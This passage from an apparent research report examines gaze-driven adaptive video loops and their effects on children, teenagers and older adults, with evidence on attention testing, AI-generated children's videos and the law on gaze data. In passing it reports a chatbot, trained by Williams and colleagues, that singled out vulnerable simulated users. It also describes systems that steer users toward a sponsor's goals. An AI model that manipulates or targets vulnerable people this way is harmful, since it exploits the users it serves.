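A related worry is that a loop could manipulate people without making them dependent. The computer scientist Louis Rosenberg has described immersive systems, such as virtual reality, as potential feedback controllers of their users. In his account, the system observes how the user reacts, compares this with what a sponsor wants the user to do or believe, and adjusts the surroundings until the two match. *Do We Need Responsible XR?* (McGill, O'Hagan and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar concern about AI glasses that could alter how their wearers perceive the world.

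The cockpit system built by Pope and colleagues aimed to keep a person fit for a task, whereas this controller pursues a target set by someone other than the user. It also depends on what it can measure, and gaze is a fairly good sign of whether someone is looking at a screen but a poor sign of whether they have changed their mind. A system that tried to steer beliefs by gaze would therefore get little feedback on whether it was working. A chatbot is better placed to steer beliefs because its users often tell it what they think.

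Influence can go unnoticed without being manipulative. Few people notice where a film editor cuts or when the music starts, and a headset that sharpens whatever the wearer looks at works best if it goes unnoticed. These techniques mostly help viewers do what they sat down to do. The crashing pan in the cookery programme is harder to defend, because it serves the platform's interest in keeping the man watching and works by startling him before he can decide whether to stay.

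A more useful test is whether the viewer would object if he knew the video was responding to his gaze. Someone training to monitor machinery might welcome a noise whenever his eyes wandered. The man with the tablet might be annoyed to learn that his looking away made the cook drop the pan. Hiding the feedback is worse because he can't object to it. A viewer can discount an advertisement he recognizes, but he has no reason to suspect that a dropped pan was meant to draw his attention back.

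The test is imperfect because people accept terms they haven't read, and someone might dislike the technique in principle but enjoy every programme made with it. Telling people about the technique might make its use more honest, but it doesn't necessarily weaken the effect, and it made no difference in the small experiment with a branching film.

A feedback loop could be good at holding people's attention without changing their opinions, because someone who watches a programme to the end may still disagree with everything in it.

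CFG's *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* argues that effects that look limited in a single exchange can compound over time. Effects on habits may compound more readily than effects on political opinions, because habits grow through repetition, while people also hear about politics from friends, newspapers and political opponents. A loop that keeps someone watching for an extra hour every night takes up seven hours of their week, whether or not it changes their mind about anything.

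## Children and adolescents

By 1969, people were running a gaze-driven feedback loop by hand in children's television. Edward Palmer, who led the research for *Sesame Street*, sat two children at a time in front of an episode with a slide show next to the television. The slide changed every seven seconds, and researchers recorded when the children looked away from the programme. If an episode held their attention 80% to 90% of the time, the producers broadcast it. If it held their attention only 50% of the time, they changed or removed material. By the fourth season, episodes rarely scored below 85%. The producers had dropped one expensive segment, "The Man from Alphabet", because it tested badly.

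### The distractor and the Distractatron

Moonbug, the London company behind the nursery-rhyme series *CoComelon*, was reportedly using a similar test in 2022. The Fordham Ram's *The CoComelon Conundrum* describes a small screen, the Distractatron, placed beside the programme a child is watching. It shows scenes of about 20 seconds in which adults do deliberately ordinary household tasks, such as pouring a cup of coffee. Staff note whenever the child looks at it. Clare Morell, a critic of the show quoted in The Blaze's *Stop letting your children watch this popular show*, says they also note the point in the episode when this happens, which would help an editor see which shot to shorten or replace. Time reports that Moonbug also looked for children's programmes that were already popular on YouTube, bought them and used YouTube's data to make them bigger.

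The *Sesame Street* test and the Distractatron are nearly identical, and both favour whatever keeps a child's eyes on the programme. But *Sesame Street* also had a curriculum with measurable goals, and its researchers check whether children have learned the intended message, according to Scholars and Storytellers, a centre that studies children's media. The Educational Testing Service independently evaluated the programme in 1970 and 1971 and found that the children who watched most learned most. Accounts of the Distractatron describe only a test of attention, which a song could pass without teaching children anything.

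Moonbug has since tried to answer this criticism. *‘CoComelon’ turns to UCLA to prove its videos aren’t addictive* (2026) reports on its work with the University of California, Los Angeles. In *Cocomelon Aims to Debunk ‘Addicting’ Concerns With Learning Principles*, the company says everything it makes follows principles from the partnership. Following principles is worthwhile, but it doesn't show what children learned from an episode.

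### Why movement holds a small child

A sudden movement or noise draws the eye before a person decides where to look. Psychologists call this bottom-up attention. Top-down attention is the kind people direct themselves, as when a child ignores the television to finish a puzzle. Babies have bottom-up attention very early, while top-down attention develops slowly through childhood and adolescence.

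Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan, said in the Brookings Institution panel discussion *Behind the Screen* (2026) that when she shows infants a new object, they look straight at it, take it in and then move on to something else. This helps them learn about a room, but it works less well with a screen that supplies something new every second or two, because each cut, flash or burst of music gives the child another reason to look before the last one has worn off.

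Whether a video makes sense affects very young children's attention less because they can't yet follow it. In 2010, Pempek and colleagues showed *Teletubbies* to 103 children aged 6 to 24 months, in a normal version and one with the shots in random order or the speech reversed. The two-year-olds looked longer at the normal version, as did the 18-month-olds to some extent. The younger babies watched both about equally. A feedback loop that rewarded looking would therefore not favor coherent stories for one-year-olds.

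Shepherd and Kidd (2024), in *Visual engagement is not synonymous with learning in young children*, tested whether holding children's gaze with movement helps them learn. They taught 3- to 6-year-olds invented names for six toy monsters while an eye tracker recorded where the children looked. Some children saw each toy on a plain grey background, and others saw it in front of a colourful moving scene. Children who saw the moving scenes looked at the screen 87% of the time, compared with 81% for the grey group. When later asked for each toy by name, they handed over the right one 47% of the time, compared with 53% for the grey group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

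Children in the moving-background group who looked longest learned the fewest names, while longer looking went with better learning when the background was grey. Shepherd and Kidd suggest that the longest lookers in the first group were overstimulated. That may be right, but a child who stares at a screen may also be tired. Only 23 children in the analysis saw the moving scenes, and the pattern did not appear in a second test, which measured learning by where the children looked.

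### Pace, fantasy and self-control

Fast programmes may also leave children less able to concentrate afterwards. In 2011, Lillard and Peterson had 60 four-year-olds spend nine minutes watching a fast cartoon, watching a slow one or drawing. The children who saw the fast cartoon then did worse than both other groups on tests of executive function, meaning mental skills such as self-control and holding things in mind.

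The two cartoons differed in much more than speed, though. Arian Namazi and Sadeghi (2024), in *The immediate impacts of TV programs on preschoolers' executive functions and attention*, reviewed 15 experiments on pace and fantasy, with 1,855 children aged 2 to 7. Seven of those that varied pace show why the design matters:

| Children | Viewing time | Same content at both speeds? | Result after the faster version |
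|---|---|---|---|
| 60, aged 4 (Lillard and Peterson) | 9 min | No | Worse executive function |
| 62, aged 4–6 | 30 min | No | More switching between activities |
| 279, aged 4–6 | About 10 min | No | Slower on movement tasks |
| 72, aged 4 | 40 min | Yes | No clear effect |
| 70, aged 2–4½ | 4 min | Yes | More switching between toys |
| 37, aged 4–7 | 3½ min | Yes | Worse orienting of attention at age 4, better at 6 |
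| 187, aged 3½–5 | 5–6 min | Yes | No overall effect |

All three experiments that compared different programmes found harm, but the four that edited the same material to two speeds had mixed results. Another experiment tried to match the content of its fast and slow programmes and found no difference in problem-solving. It is therefore doubtful that fast cutting alone does much damage. However, most of the edited videos were far shorter than a normal sitting, and the 40-minute version of *Sesame Street* was slower than most modern programmes.

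The evidence against fantasy, meaning events that break the rules of the real world, is somewhat more consistent. Arian Namazi and Sadeghi conclude that fantasy weakens inhibitory control. In *Viewing Fantastical Events in Animated Television Shows*, Li, Hsueh and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned Chinese preschoolers to watch videos with many or few fantastical events. In the first of three experiments, with 90 children, those who saw many scored lower immediately afterwards on tests of skills such as working memory and sustained attention.

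These experiments measured children within minutes of viewing, so they can't show lasting harm. They do suggest that a loop that used a series of impossible events to keep a child watching might leave the child harder to settle afterwards. A programme that sped up or grew stranger each time a child looked away could have a larger effect than one with a fixed pace, or the child might get used to it. No known experiment has tested this.

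### Gaze as a sign of learning

The strongest case for giving children adaptive video comes from an Ohio State University study described in ScienceBlog's *AI Can Spot the Exact Moments Kids Start to Learn*. Jason Coronel and colleagues showed 197 children aged 4 to 8 a four-minute video about how animals use camouflage and tested their knowledge before and after. A machine-learning program then searched the eye-tracking data for links between where the children looked and how well they understood camouflage.

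The study found seven moments at which gaze was a good indicator of learning. One came early, when the presenter asked viewers to help find her animated sidekick, Squeaks. Another came at the start of the definition of camouflage, with words on the screen. Many of the seven came at transitions between parts of the lesson, when children may organize what they have just seen.

Coronel hopes to build a system that notices when a child isn't following and responds with a different example or a slower pace. This could be a real benefit because a four-year-old is much worse at explaining that she got lost when the owl appeared than the adults in the cube game were at saying how hard they found it, and a teacher with a full class may not find out for weeks. The program also learned to predict test results, so its measure of success was closer to that of *Sesame Street* than to that of the Distractatron.

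The study's seven key moments come from one video, and a newly generated lesson would have no record of its own key moments. Although where children looked predicted how much they learned, steering a child's gaze to the same place might not improve learning. Children who already follow lessons well may both look in the right place and learn more. An adaptive version would need a trial that compared it with the ordinary video and tested what children remembered. Meanwhile, a producer could use the method in a laboratory to find where many children stop following the lesson, and revise that part for everyone.

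### AI-made videos for children

Most AI-made children's videos on social platforms are made by a very different process. Lajka's *How generated AI videos are distorting your child's YouTube feed* describes a New York Times review of more than 1,000 videos that YouTube recommended to young children. In one version of "Old MacDonald Had a Farm", a horse with two arms and four legs hatches from an egg. This is a real video on YouTube, unlike the invented example of the five-legged dog in the cookery programme. Radesky told the Brookings panel that such bizarre images are a common way of catching attention, along with explosions, sparkles and surprise eggs.

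In one 15-minute session that followed a *CoComelon* song, more than 40% of the Shorts that Lajka's team watched appeared to contain AI-generated pictures. The figure comes from that session alone, although Rachel Franz of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, quoted it at Brookings as if it applied to popular preschool shows in general.

Kapwing, a video-editing company, checked 10,742 TikTok videos and classed 59% of those shown to new accounts as "AI slop", meaning low-quality generated material, according to Constantin (2026), in *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*. This was three times the rate on YouTube Shorts. The News International's *60% of TikTok's feed is now AI slop, report finds* (2026) reports that people had made only three of 100 videos under the hashtag #cartoonkids. New accounts have no viewing history, so a child who watches the same three programmes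 every day may see much less AI slop than these figures suggest.

It is hard to say how much AI video children watch. Kapwing identified 278 channels devoted to AI videos, with 63 billion views in total, according to the Chinese newspaper report *AI垃圾视频泛滥影响儿童对真实世界认知* (张, 2026). But those channels serve all ages, and a view may mean only that one clip started when the last one ended. Still, YouTube and TikTok recommend AI videos, which get enormous numbers of views, whereas Deezer keeps AI songs out of its recommendations and few people play them.

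Some of the channels already run a crude feedback loop. 张 describes accounts that keep trying different cover pictures, characters and scenes, and select whatever gets the most plays. One channel, which makes road-safety videos for children, had uploaded more than 4,000 videos since April 2025, or about ten a day. With that many attempts, a maker can find out what holds children's attention without understanding why. Gaze data would speed this up by showing which seconds of a clip held which children's attention.

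AI-made videos for children are often of poor quality. For *Child-Oriented AIGC Video Risk Reviewing*, Mi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three specialists in child education label the risks to preschoolers in 605 AI-made videos from TikTok, YouTube and the Chinese platform RedNote. The most frequent risks included distorted bodies, dangerous behaviour that a child might copy, missing safety cues and confused logic. In one road-safety clip the paper describes, a child crossing the road turns into a balloon and floats away. The researchers picked videos tagged as both AI and children's content, so the collection shows which faults occur but not how often children see them.

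Franz argues that preschoolers are still learning how balls roll and where animals come from, and may accept errors in AI-made videos as facts. This is plausible, and the fantasy experiments give some reason to expect a brief loss of self-control too. But those experiments used conventional cartoons, and there is no good evidence yet that AI-made videos do lasting harm to children's understanding of the world. Children have also long watched unrealistic shows, such as those with talking trains. Syeda Jaria Hassan, a former Montessori teacher in Pakistan who makes AI videos full time, told Lajka that ordinary children's channels rely on visual effects just as heavily.

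The tools can also serve better purposes. David Lowenstein, a former executive at PBS Kids, the American public broadcaster's children's service, told the Brookings panel that AI could adapt stories to a child's reading level or produce good programmes in dozens of languages.

In April 2026, more than 200 organizations and experts demanded that YouTube ban AI-generated videos from YouTube Kids, its app for children, and stop recommending them to anyone under 18. YouTube replied that it already limited AI content in the app to a small set of high-quality channels, according to *AI ‘slop’ is flooding YouTube Kids* (Gioino, 2026). But Lajka's team had found realistic AI videos there, and YouTube removed the three examples they sent.

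The company has since done more, but large gaps remain. Mashable's *AI content to be automatically labeled on YouTube* (2026) reports that the automatic labels announced in May do not apply to YouTube Kids and cover only realistic-looking footage, so a cartoon horse with six limbs gets no label on either service. Constantin's *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (2026) reports that by June, YouTube had closed 16 channels with 4.7 billion views and was testing surveys that ask viewers to identify slop. Surveys are a sensible check on watch time, but two-year-olds can't complete them. Oisin's *YouTube Won't Block AI Content, But You Can Try To Limit It* (2026) reports that in November, YouTube still had no setting to block AI content.

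Parents sometimes want a video to be absorbing. Radesky says that many exhausted families without childcare use YouTube to keep a child occupied while they work, and her research finds heavier use among lower-income families. A feedback loop that held a toddler's attention for an extra half hour might sell well for that reason. Digital Wellness Lab cites studies that link using devices to calm children with more problematic screen use and, between the ages of 3 and 5, with stronger emotional reactions. Causation could run either way, since parents of easily upset children have more reason to hand over a phone.

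### Teenagers and feeds

Teenagers can follow a plot, and they control their attention much better than toddlers do. Research on them has concentrated on feeds and mood. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of 355,358 adolescents in Britain and the United States and found that use of digital technology accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. At that level, a teenager whose use was one standard deviation above average would be expected to score about 0.06 standard deviations lower on well-being.

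Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues replied in 2020 that the analysis had hidden stronger links by combining social media with television and other screens, and girls with boys. Separating them is reasonable, because an average over all screens is weak evidence about Instagram. But a stronger correlation among girls doesn't show that social media caused their unhappiness. When Haidt made the wider case in *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the psychologist Candice Odgers objected that young people who already have mental health problems may use social media more, or differently.

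In 2022, Orben, Przybylski and colleagues reported on a study that followed 17,409 British people aged 10 to 21 over time. Heavier use of social media predicted slightly lower life satisfaction a year later for girls aged 11 to 13, for boys aged 14 and 15, and for both sexes at around 19. Lower satisfaction also predicted heavier use a year later, so the influence probably runs in both directions. The age differences suggest that adolescents are more sensitive to social media at some ages than at others, although a study of this kind can't rule out every other cause.

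As in the research on adults, a small average effect may hide larger effects on some people. Beyens and colleagues (2020) asked 63 Dutch adolescents several times a day for a week how they felt and how much they had been using social media. After passively scrolling, 46% tended to feel better, 44% felt no different and 10% felt worse. This is decent evidence that the effect varies from person to person. But 10% of 63 is only six people, so the true share who feel worse could easily be 4% or 19%, and a week of mood reports is weak evidence about depression.

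What teenagers see varies too. In *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025), researchers scrolled through the app's main feed with adult and youth accounts. A language model classified fewer than 10% of the videos as harmful for most accounts, but about 14% for one youth account and 25% for another. The model used only the videos' descriptions, and the audit did not measure any effect on viewers. Still, two teenagers who spend the same amount of time on TikTok may see quite different videos, and studies that record only time spent would miss this difference.

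Experiments would be more convincing, but the large 2020 trial in which people left Facebook or Instagram recruited adults. None of this shows how a generator that followed a teenager's eyes would affect mood or sleep, and forecasts that it would be far worse than a feed are guesses. The problem with averages applies here too, because a loop that adapts to each viewer might single out vulnerable teenagers without anyone intending it, as the chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues did with its simulated users.

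## Older adults and people with impaired control of attention

Most older people control their attention well. *Short-form video usage and cognitive function among rural older adults* (Fu, Fei and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 6% of people aged 60 and over in China have dementia. A larger share have milder problems with memory or thinking, but most have neither. Healthy ageing makes people slower, but researchers still dispute whether it also makes them easier to distract. Distractibility matters more than speed for a loop that relies on distractions such as crashing pans.

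### Ignoring distractions

*Inhibition Plasticity in Older Adults* describes the pessimistic view, the inhibitory deficit hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a healthy mind keeps out irrelevant material, clears away what it no longer needs and holds back automatic responses. If these abilities weaken with age, irrelevant material takes up space in short-term memory, which makes people slower and more forgetful.

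Some experiments suggest that older adults have more trouble ignoring distractions and holding back responses. In *Executive function abilities in cognitively healthy young and older adults* (2023), 49 people completed sentences, first with a sensible word and then with an unrelated one. Holding back the obvious word slowed the older group more, by 1.13 standard deviations, which means the average older person is slowed more than about 87% of young adults. In *Effects of Aging and Distractors on Detection of Redundant Visual Targets* (2014), people watched for the letter X. A second X helped older people more than younger ones when it replaced a distracting O, but not when it filled an empty space. *Age-Related Differences in Neural Networks for Error Detection and Inhibitory Control* (2026) also found a large age gap in correct responses on an inhibition task.

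Other studies found the opposite. *A comprehensive study of cognitive control in healthy aging* (2025) gave a long series of tests to young adults and to older groups, including people over 80. The older groups were slower and missed more signals, but the young adults more often responded when they should have held back and were more disrupted by conflicting information. *Flanker interference at both stimulus and response levels decreases with age* (2024) also found less interference with age, though the size of the effect varied a lot between studies.

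Older people's slowness probably explains part of the disagreement. Suppose a young person takes one second on an easy task and two on a hard one, and an older person takes 50% longer on both. The hard task adds one second for the young person and one and a half for the older one, even though it doubles the time for both. Guay and Boller (2025), in *Inhibitory Control in Aging*, reviewed 22 studies in which people responded to one symbol and ignored its neighbours. Older people were slower, especially when the neighbours conflicted with the target. General slowing may account for some of the difference, and the results for accuracy were mixed.

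As people age, they keep their knowledge much better than their speed. *When fakes feel real* (Washburn, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared two groups of volunteers, with average ages of 72 and 24, on the same tests. The older group scored 2.09 standard deviations lower on fluid abilities, such as quick reasoning, but 0.98 higher on accumulated knowledge. The older group also had nearly two more years of education, which may explain some of its advantage in knowledge.

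These tasks are very different from ordinary viewing, and none of them tested whether a noise or a sudden movement would keep an older person watching a programme. The evidence that older people respond more slowly is much stronger than the evidence that they are more easily distracted.

### Short video after 60

Watching short videos is common among older people in China. In *Does digital technology make people healthier* (2024), 46.5% of 907 older adults watched them every day and 36.6% never did. Fu and colleagues visited 1,501 people aged 65 and over in a rural county and found that 54% watched for at least half an hour a day. Use fell steeply with age, from 76% of those in their late sixties to 20% of those aged 80 and over. The typical user watched for two hours a day, and half of users only watched and swiped, without liking, commenting or sharing.

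Estimates of problematic use vary widely. *Health correlates and health-related outcomes associated with smartphone-related addictive behaviors* (Jiang, Yao and Wu, 2026), a review of 22 studies, includes the first two figures below. The third comes from *Algorithm-associated digital addiction among older adults* (Li, Yu and Tian, 2026).

| Sample | Share at risk or above the study's cut-off | Source |
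|---|---|---|
| 3,121 South Korean smartphone users aged 60–69, national household survey | 14.6% | Jiang and colleagues |
| 94 visitors to a Turkish support centre for older people | 48% | Jiang and colleagues |
| 367 Chinese platform users aged 60 and over, convenience sample | 77% | Li and colleagues |

Li and colleagues recruited some of their participants online, through open channels that probably attracted keen users. Nearly 89% of the sample regularly used Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok.

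No study in the review used a cut-off validated for older people. The Turkish study used a cut-off of 31 for women and 33 for men, on a scale from 10 to 60. A Chinese study used 21 on the same scale, so a woman who scored 25 would be classed as having a problem in the Chinese study but not in the Turkish one. Some of the questionnaires also include questions about disruption to school or work, which have little relevance to retired people.

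The Korean survey is the best of the three because it sampled households across the country, but it measured smartphone use in general. For short video, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Relationship Between Short Video Addiction Tendency and Depression Among Rural Older Adults*, surveyed 872 rural users aged 60 and over. Respondents averaged 12.1 on a scale from 6 to 42, or about 2 out of 7 on each question, which is evidence against an epidemic.

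Older people in Europe seem to be at lower risk than the young. *Problematic smartphone usage in the Austrian general population* (2025) found that the odds of spending three or more hours a day on a smartphone were about 97% lower for people aged 65 and over than for those under 25. *Evolution of Problematic Mobile Phone Use in the Spanish Population* (2025) puts problematic use at 3.2% in 2024 and links it especially to being under 35.

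There is much less evidence on older adults than on children. Arian Namazi and Sadeghi reviewed 15 experiments on how the pace and fantasy of programmes affect young children. Jiang and colleagues found one randomized trial in older people, which tested whether exercises improved the posture of 60 people with smartphone addiction. The exercises helped their necks, but the trial did not show any change in their phone habits. No known experiment has compared fast and slow videos, or fixed and adaptive ones, in people over 60.

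### Loneliness, sleep and the direction of cause

Jiang and colleagues found fairly consistent links between problematic phone use and poor sleep, depression and anxiety, and somewhat less consistent links with loneliness. But 18 of the 22 studies they reviewed measured people only once, so those studies can't show whether phone use causes these problems or results from them. For example, an older adult who already sleeps badly may watch videos at night because she is awake.

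The links are also weak for short video. In Dong and colleagues' survey, addiction scores correlated at 0.27 with depression and −0.13 with sleep efficiency, the share of time in bed that a person spends asleep. Those figures correspond to about 7% of the variation in depression and under 2% in sleep efficiency.

It isn't clear that the heaviest users are the loneliest. In *Which Ties Matter?*, Yang, Yu and Gao (2026) surveyed 385 Chinese short-video users aged 60 and over. Those with more family support scored higher on an adapted addiction scale, and higher scorers were more satisfied with their lives (r = 0.41). Yang and colleagues suggest that a secure family life frees people to enjoy the videos. Some people may also tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire, which would raise both scores. Higher scorers on the addiction scale also seemed slightly less connected to others,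 but this is weak evidence because the paper is inconsistent about whether a high score on the connection measure means more connection or more loneliness.

Studies that follow people over time are more useful. *The relationships between social internet use, social contact, and loneliness* (2025) tracked 1,923 Dutch people aged 55 to 98 over four rounds of interviews. Using the internet socially predicted slightly less loneliness later (β = −0.07), while loneliness did not predict later use. This finding concerns messages and calls more than videos. *Loneliness and Problematic Media Use* (2025) pooled longitudinal studies of people of various ages and found that loneliness weakly predicted later problematic use (r of about 0.10 in models that adjusted for other factors). *The relationship between positive exercise experiences and mobile phone addiction tendencies* (Chen, Huang and Hu, 2025)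 surveyed 828 older Chinese adults three times over nine months. Early in the study, enjoying exercise predicted less phone addiction later, and phone addiction predicted less enjoyment of exercise. It seems most likely that influence runs in both directions, with small effects each way.

### Technology use and slower decline

Most data link older adults' use of digital technology to better cognitive health, contrary to the fear that screens damage ageing minds. *A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging* (Benge and Scullin, 2025) pooled 57 studies of 411,430 adults over 50. The odds of cognitive impairment among users of digital technology were 0.42 times those among non-users. If 20% of non-users were impaired, about 9.5% of users would be. Users also had a 26% lower risk of cognitive decline over time, and the associations remained after adjustment for health, income and education.

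In *Associations of internet use and specific patterns with cognitive function*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report a smaller pooled estimate. Internet users had 1.49 times the odds of good cognitive function, or 1.11 times after a correction for studies that may have gone unpublished. Using the internet for entertainment appeared to be linked to good cognitive function about as strongly as using it for practical tasks. Results varied widely between studies. According to the paper's text, dropping one poor study made no material difference, but the accompanying chart gives an estimate of 2.87.

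Fu and colleagues found the same pattern for short video. Users scored 5.5 points higher than non-users on a 30-point test of memory, attention and other abilities, and 3 points higher after adjustment for age, schooling, health and habits. Since these factors explained nearly half of the gap, unmeasured factors could well explain more of it. Fu and colleagues argue that the gap does not arise only because people with better cognition are more likely to use short video, since it was widest among people who did not read, exercise or watch television. But the gap may be widest in that group because being able to use an app is a stronger sign of good cognition in people who do none of those things.

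Users who watched for leisure had lower scores, but this may be weak evidence that passive viewing is harmful. Leisure was a motive for 97.8% of users, so if they were compared with the remaining users, the comparison group had only about 18 people.

Reverse causation also seems likely in *Technology Activities and Cognitive Trajectories Among Community-Dwelling Older Adults* (2025), an American study. People who took up online banking or social media declined more slowly in orientation, their awareness of things like the date. People who stopped shopping online lost memory faster, but it is more plausible that failing memory made them stop than that stopping harmed their memory. Technology may still help, but the safest conclusion is that ordinary use shows no sign of general harm. An eye-tracking feedback loop that displaced sleep or company could have different effects, and these studies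 did not include one.

### Taking generated faces for real

Washburn and colleagues showed 147 people real and generated faces for six seconds each. During the last three seconds, people rated how real the face looked, from 0 for certainly fake to 10 for certainly real. The researchers then subtracted 5 from each rating, so that 0 marks the midpoint. Both age groups found the generated faces more convincing than the real ones:

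| Average rating | Real faces | Generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| Younger adults | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Older adults | 0.17 | 1.28 |

This is good evidence of an age difference for still faces. But the researchers had removed generated pictures with obvious flaws, so the test provides little evidence about errors such as a horse with six legs.

Studies have found mixed results on whether older people are worse at recognizing AI-generated media. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (2023), the chance of spotting one faked video rose by 3.3 percentage points with each extra ten years of age, although most people of any age missed it. In *Deepfakes and scientific knowledge dissemination* (2023), adults identified 46% of faked videos and students at Carnegie Mellon University identified 80%, but the groups differed in many ways besides age. In *Human perception of AI-generated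 post-treatment orthodontic facial images* (2026), 63% of all participants mistook AI-enhanced smiles for real ones, and older people did so more often. In *AI virtual digital human influencers vs. human influencers* (2026), older Chinese viewers were confident that they could tell AI presenters of health videos from human ones, but they had no reliable way to do so.

Training can help people tell generated faces from real ones. *What you see is not what you get anymore* (2025) cites experiments in which accuracy was 48% without training and 59% after people had studied typical flaws in generated faces. The benefit may not last as generators stop producing those flaws.

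None of these studies measured whether people who fail to recognise generated media watch it for longer. They might not, since someone can enjoy a clip of a dog while knowing it is generated, and the viewers in Shi and colleagues' experiment looked at real and generated clips in much the same way when they weren't trying to spot fakes. Financial loss is a more serious concern, because fraud depends on deceiving the victim and watch time does not. Washburn and colleagues warn of exploitation, but they measured ratings of faces, not financial losses.

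### Adaptive media in care

Some treatments aim to steer a patient's attention. After a stroke, some patients ignore everything on one side, usually the left, and may leave half the food on a plate. Therapists train them to look toward the neglected side. A gaze-driven content loop could move a character to the left whenever the patient's eyes stayed on the right, and then make the prompts fainter as the patient improved. Success would be judged by improvement in everyday tasks such as eating, rather than by performance on the screen. Evidence for existing treatments is weak. Longley and colleagues reviewed 65 trials in 2021 and concluded that the treatments' effectiveness remained unproven.

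Eye tracking has a gentler use in dementia care, where carers often use photographs or music to prompt memories. Woods and colleagues reviewed 22 trials of this practice, called reminiscence therapy, in 2018 and found small and inconsistent benefits. *Eye2Recall* did something similar with older people, choosing its questions based on where they looked. A system that detected which face in a wedding photograph someone kept looking at could help a person who struggles to find words. Viewing time would be a poor measure of success here too, because a long look could mean recognition or confusion.

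### ADHD and cognitive impairment

Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) involves lasting trouble with attention, impulsiveness or both. Ra and colleagues (2018) followed 2,587 American teenagers for two years, starting when none had significant symptoms. Symptoms appeared in 4.6% of those who used no kind of digital media many times a day and in 9.5% of those who used seven kinds that often. The teenagers reported their own symptoms, and early signs of ADHD may have drawn some of them to the media.

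Munoz and colleagues found in 2003 that people with ADHD made more unwanted saccades when asked to hold their gaze still. A feedback loop could exploit this without diagnosing anyone. In the earlier example, comparing two editing styles took about six hours of one person's viewing. Someone who looked away three times as often would give the software the same number of look-aways in about two hours, so it would learn sooner what brought that person back. But frequent glances also make attention harder to judge, since a person may follow a story well while looking around the room.

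Much less is known about heavy viewing among people with dementia. Surveys tend to exclude them. Fu and colleagues, for example, excluded anyone too ill to complete the assessment. A person who forgets having seen a clip might watch it again with fresh interest, and a feedback loop would count every repeat as a success.

### When the tracker misreads older eyes

Many of the accuracy figures for eye trackers come from students, whose eyes are easier to measure than those of older adults. Glasses add reflections and distort the image of the eye, and Belopolsky and Perdreau's webcam tracker did worse with people who wore them. Surgeons treat cataracts by replacing the eye's clouded lens with an artificial one, which can produce bright reflections that software mistakes for the glint.

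Drooping eyelids may cause larger errors. If a lid hides the top quarter of a 4 mm pupil, the middle of the visible part is 0.5 mm below the pupil's true center. In an infrared tracker, the distance between pupil and glint changes by roughly 0.08 mm for each degree the eye turns, so a simple program would place the gaze about six degrees too low, or 6 cm on a laptop 60 cm away. Better software estimates the hidden edge, and calibration removes a constant error. But lids tend to droop further as people tire, so the error could grow during the evening.

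A woman watching the lower half of the screen might then appear to be looking at the keyboard. The loop would register lost attention and make a pan drop in the video, although she had been following the recipe. If her eyes reacted slowly to the noise, it might try a louder one. Pupils shrink with age, so a score that treated small pupils as a sign of boredom would underrate her interest. The score could also be too high if it treated long fixations as a sign of interest.

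Calibrating the tracker for each person would help with most of these problems, but not with changes during a session. Nobody has published a test of how often a content loop would misjudge older viewers. A company that checked only average accuracy across all users could easily miss these errors.

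## Legal limits on gaze data and attention-holding design

No known law mentions gaze-driven content loops. How a company may use them depends on rules written for other things, such as fingerprints, social media feeds and misleading sales pages.

Suppose a company sells an app that runs the whole loop, as in the cookery programme. The company makes every clip itself, for one viewer at a time. Because nobody uploads or shares anything, the app probably falls outside several of the laws meant for TikTok.

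### When gaze is sensitive data in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers any information about an identifiable person, including gaze readings tied to an account. A company needs a legal ground for using these readings, such as the viewer's consent or a "legitimate interest" that the viewer's own interests don't outweigh. It must also tell the viewer what it is measuring and why. An app that secretly tracked a viewer's eyes would break the law even if the programme were harmless.

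Stricter rules apply to special categories of data, which a company like this could normally use only with explicit consent. Biometric data, meaning measurements of the body or behaviour that allow unique identification, is one of these categories only when a company uses it to identify someone. The category would cover eye movements used to work out which member of a household was watching, but not those used only to calculate an attention score.

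Health data is another special category, and the EU's Court of Justice reads it broadly enough to include facts that a company infers. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the court held that the protection of special categories applies even if the information is wrong. So viewers whom a gaze test wrongly flagged as ill would have the same protection as those it flagged correctly. It is less clear whether a plain gaze record is health data just because someone could run such a test on it. A court might well reject that reading, because it would also cover most videos of people walking.

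The EU is revising these rules through a package called the data omnibus. The European Commission had suggested a narrower definition of personal data, but White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing one. They were less protective about AI training. According to Soares (2026), in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage*, their text recognizes legitimate interest as a ground for training and removes the unconditional right to object that the Commission had proposed.

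Soares writes about footage from smart glasses, but the same change could let the company train a simulated viewer on its users' gaze records without asking them first. A user who objected would have to give reasons related to their own situation. None of this is law yet, because the member states still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

### Biometric and neural data in the United States

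The United States has no general federal privacy law, and the state laws that seem most relevant mostly miss eye movements:

| State law | What it protects | Does it cover gaze? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, 2008 | Iris and retina scans, face geometry | No, unless the tracker also maps the face |
| Washington, 2023 | Health data, including bodily or behavioural data that identify a person | Only if gaze identifies the viewer or the company infers his health from it |
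| Colorado, 2024 | Biological data, including neural data, used for identification | Not for an attention score |
| California, 2024 | Measurements of nervous system activity, but not inferences from other data | Probably not |
| Montana, 2025 | Neural data, but not physical effects such as pupil dilation | Probably not |

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act matters most to companies because people can sue under it for $1,000, or $5,000 if the violation was reckless or intentional. A webcam tracker may carry more legal risk than an infrared one because it analyses the whole face, while an infrared tracker that follows the pupil and glint doesn't scan the pattern of the iris. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the law doesn't cover face measurements that can't identify anyone.

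California's neural data law would protect the EEG recordings that MindPilot used to choose pictures, but probably not gaze readings used for the same purpose. UNESCO's 2025 recommendation on neurotechnology also covers other bodily data when someone uses them to infer mental states, but governments don't have to follow it.

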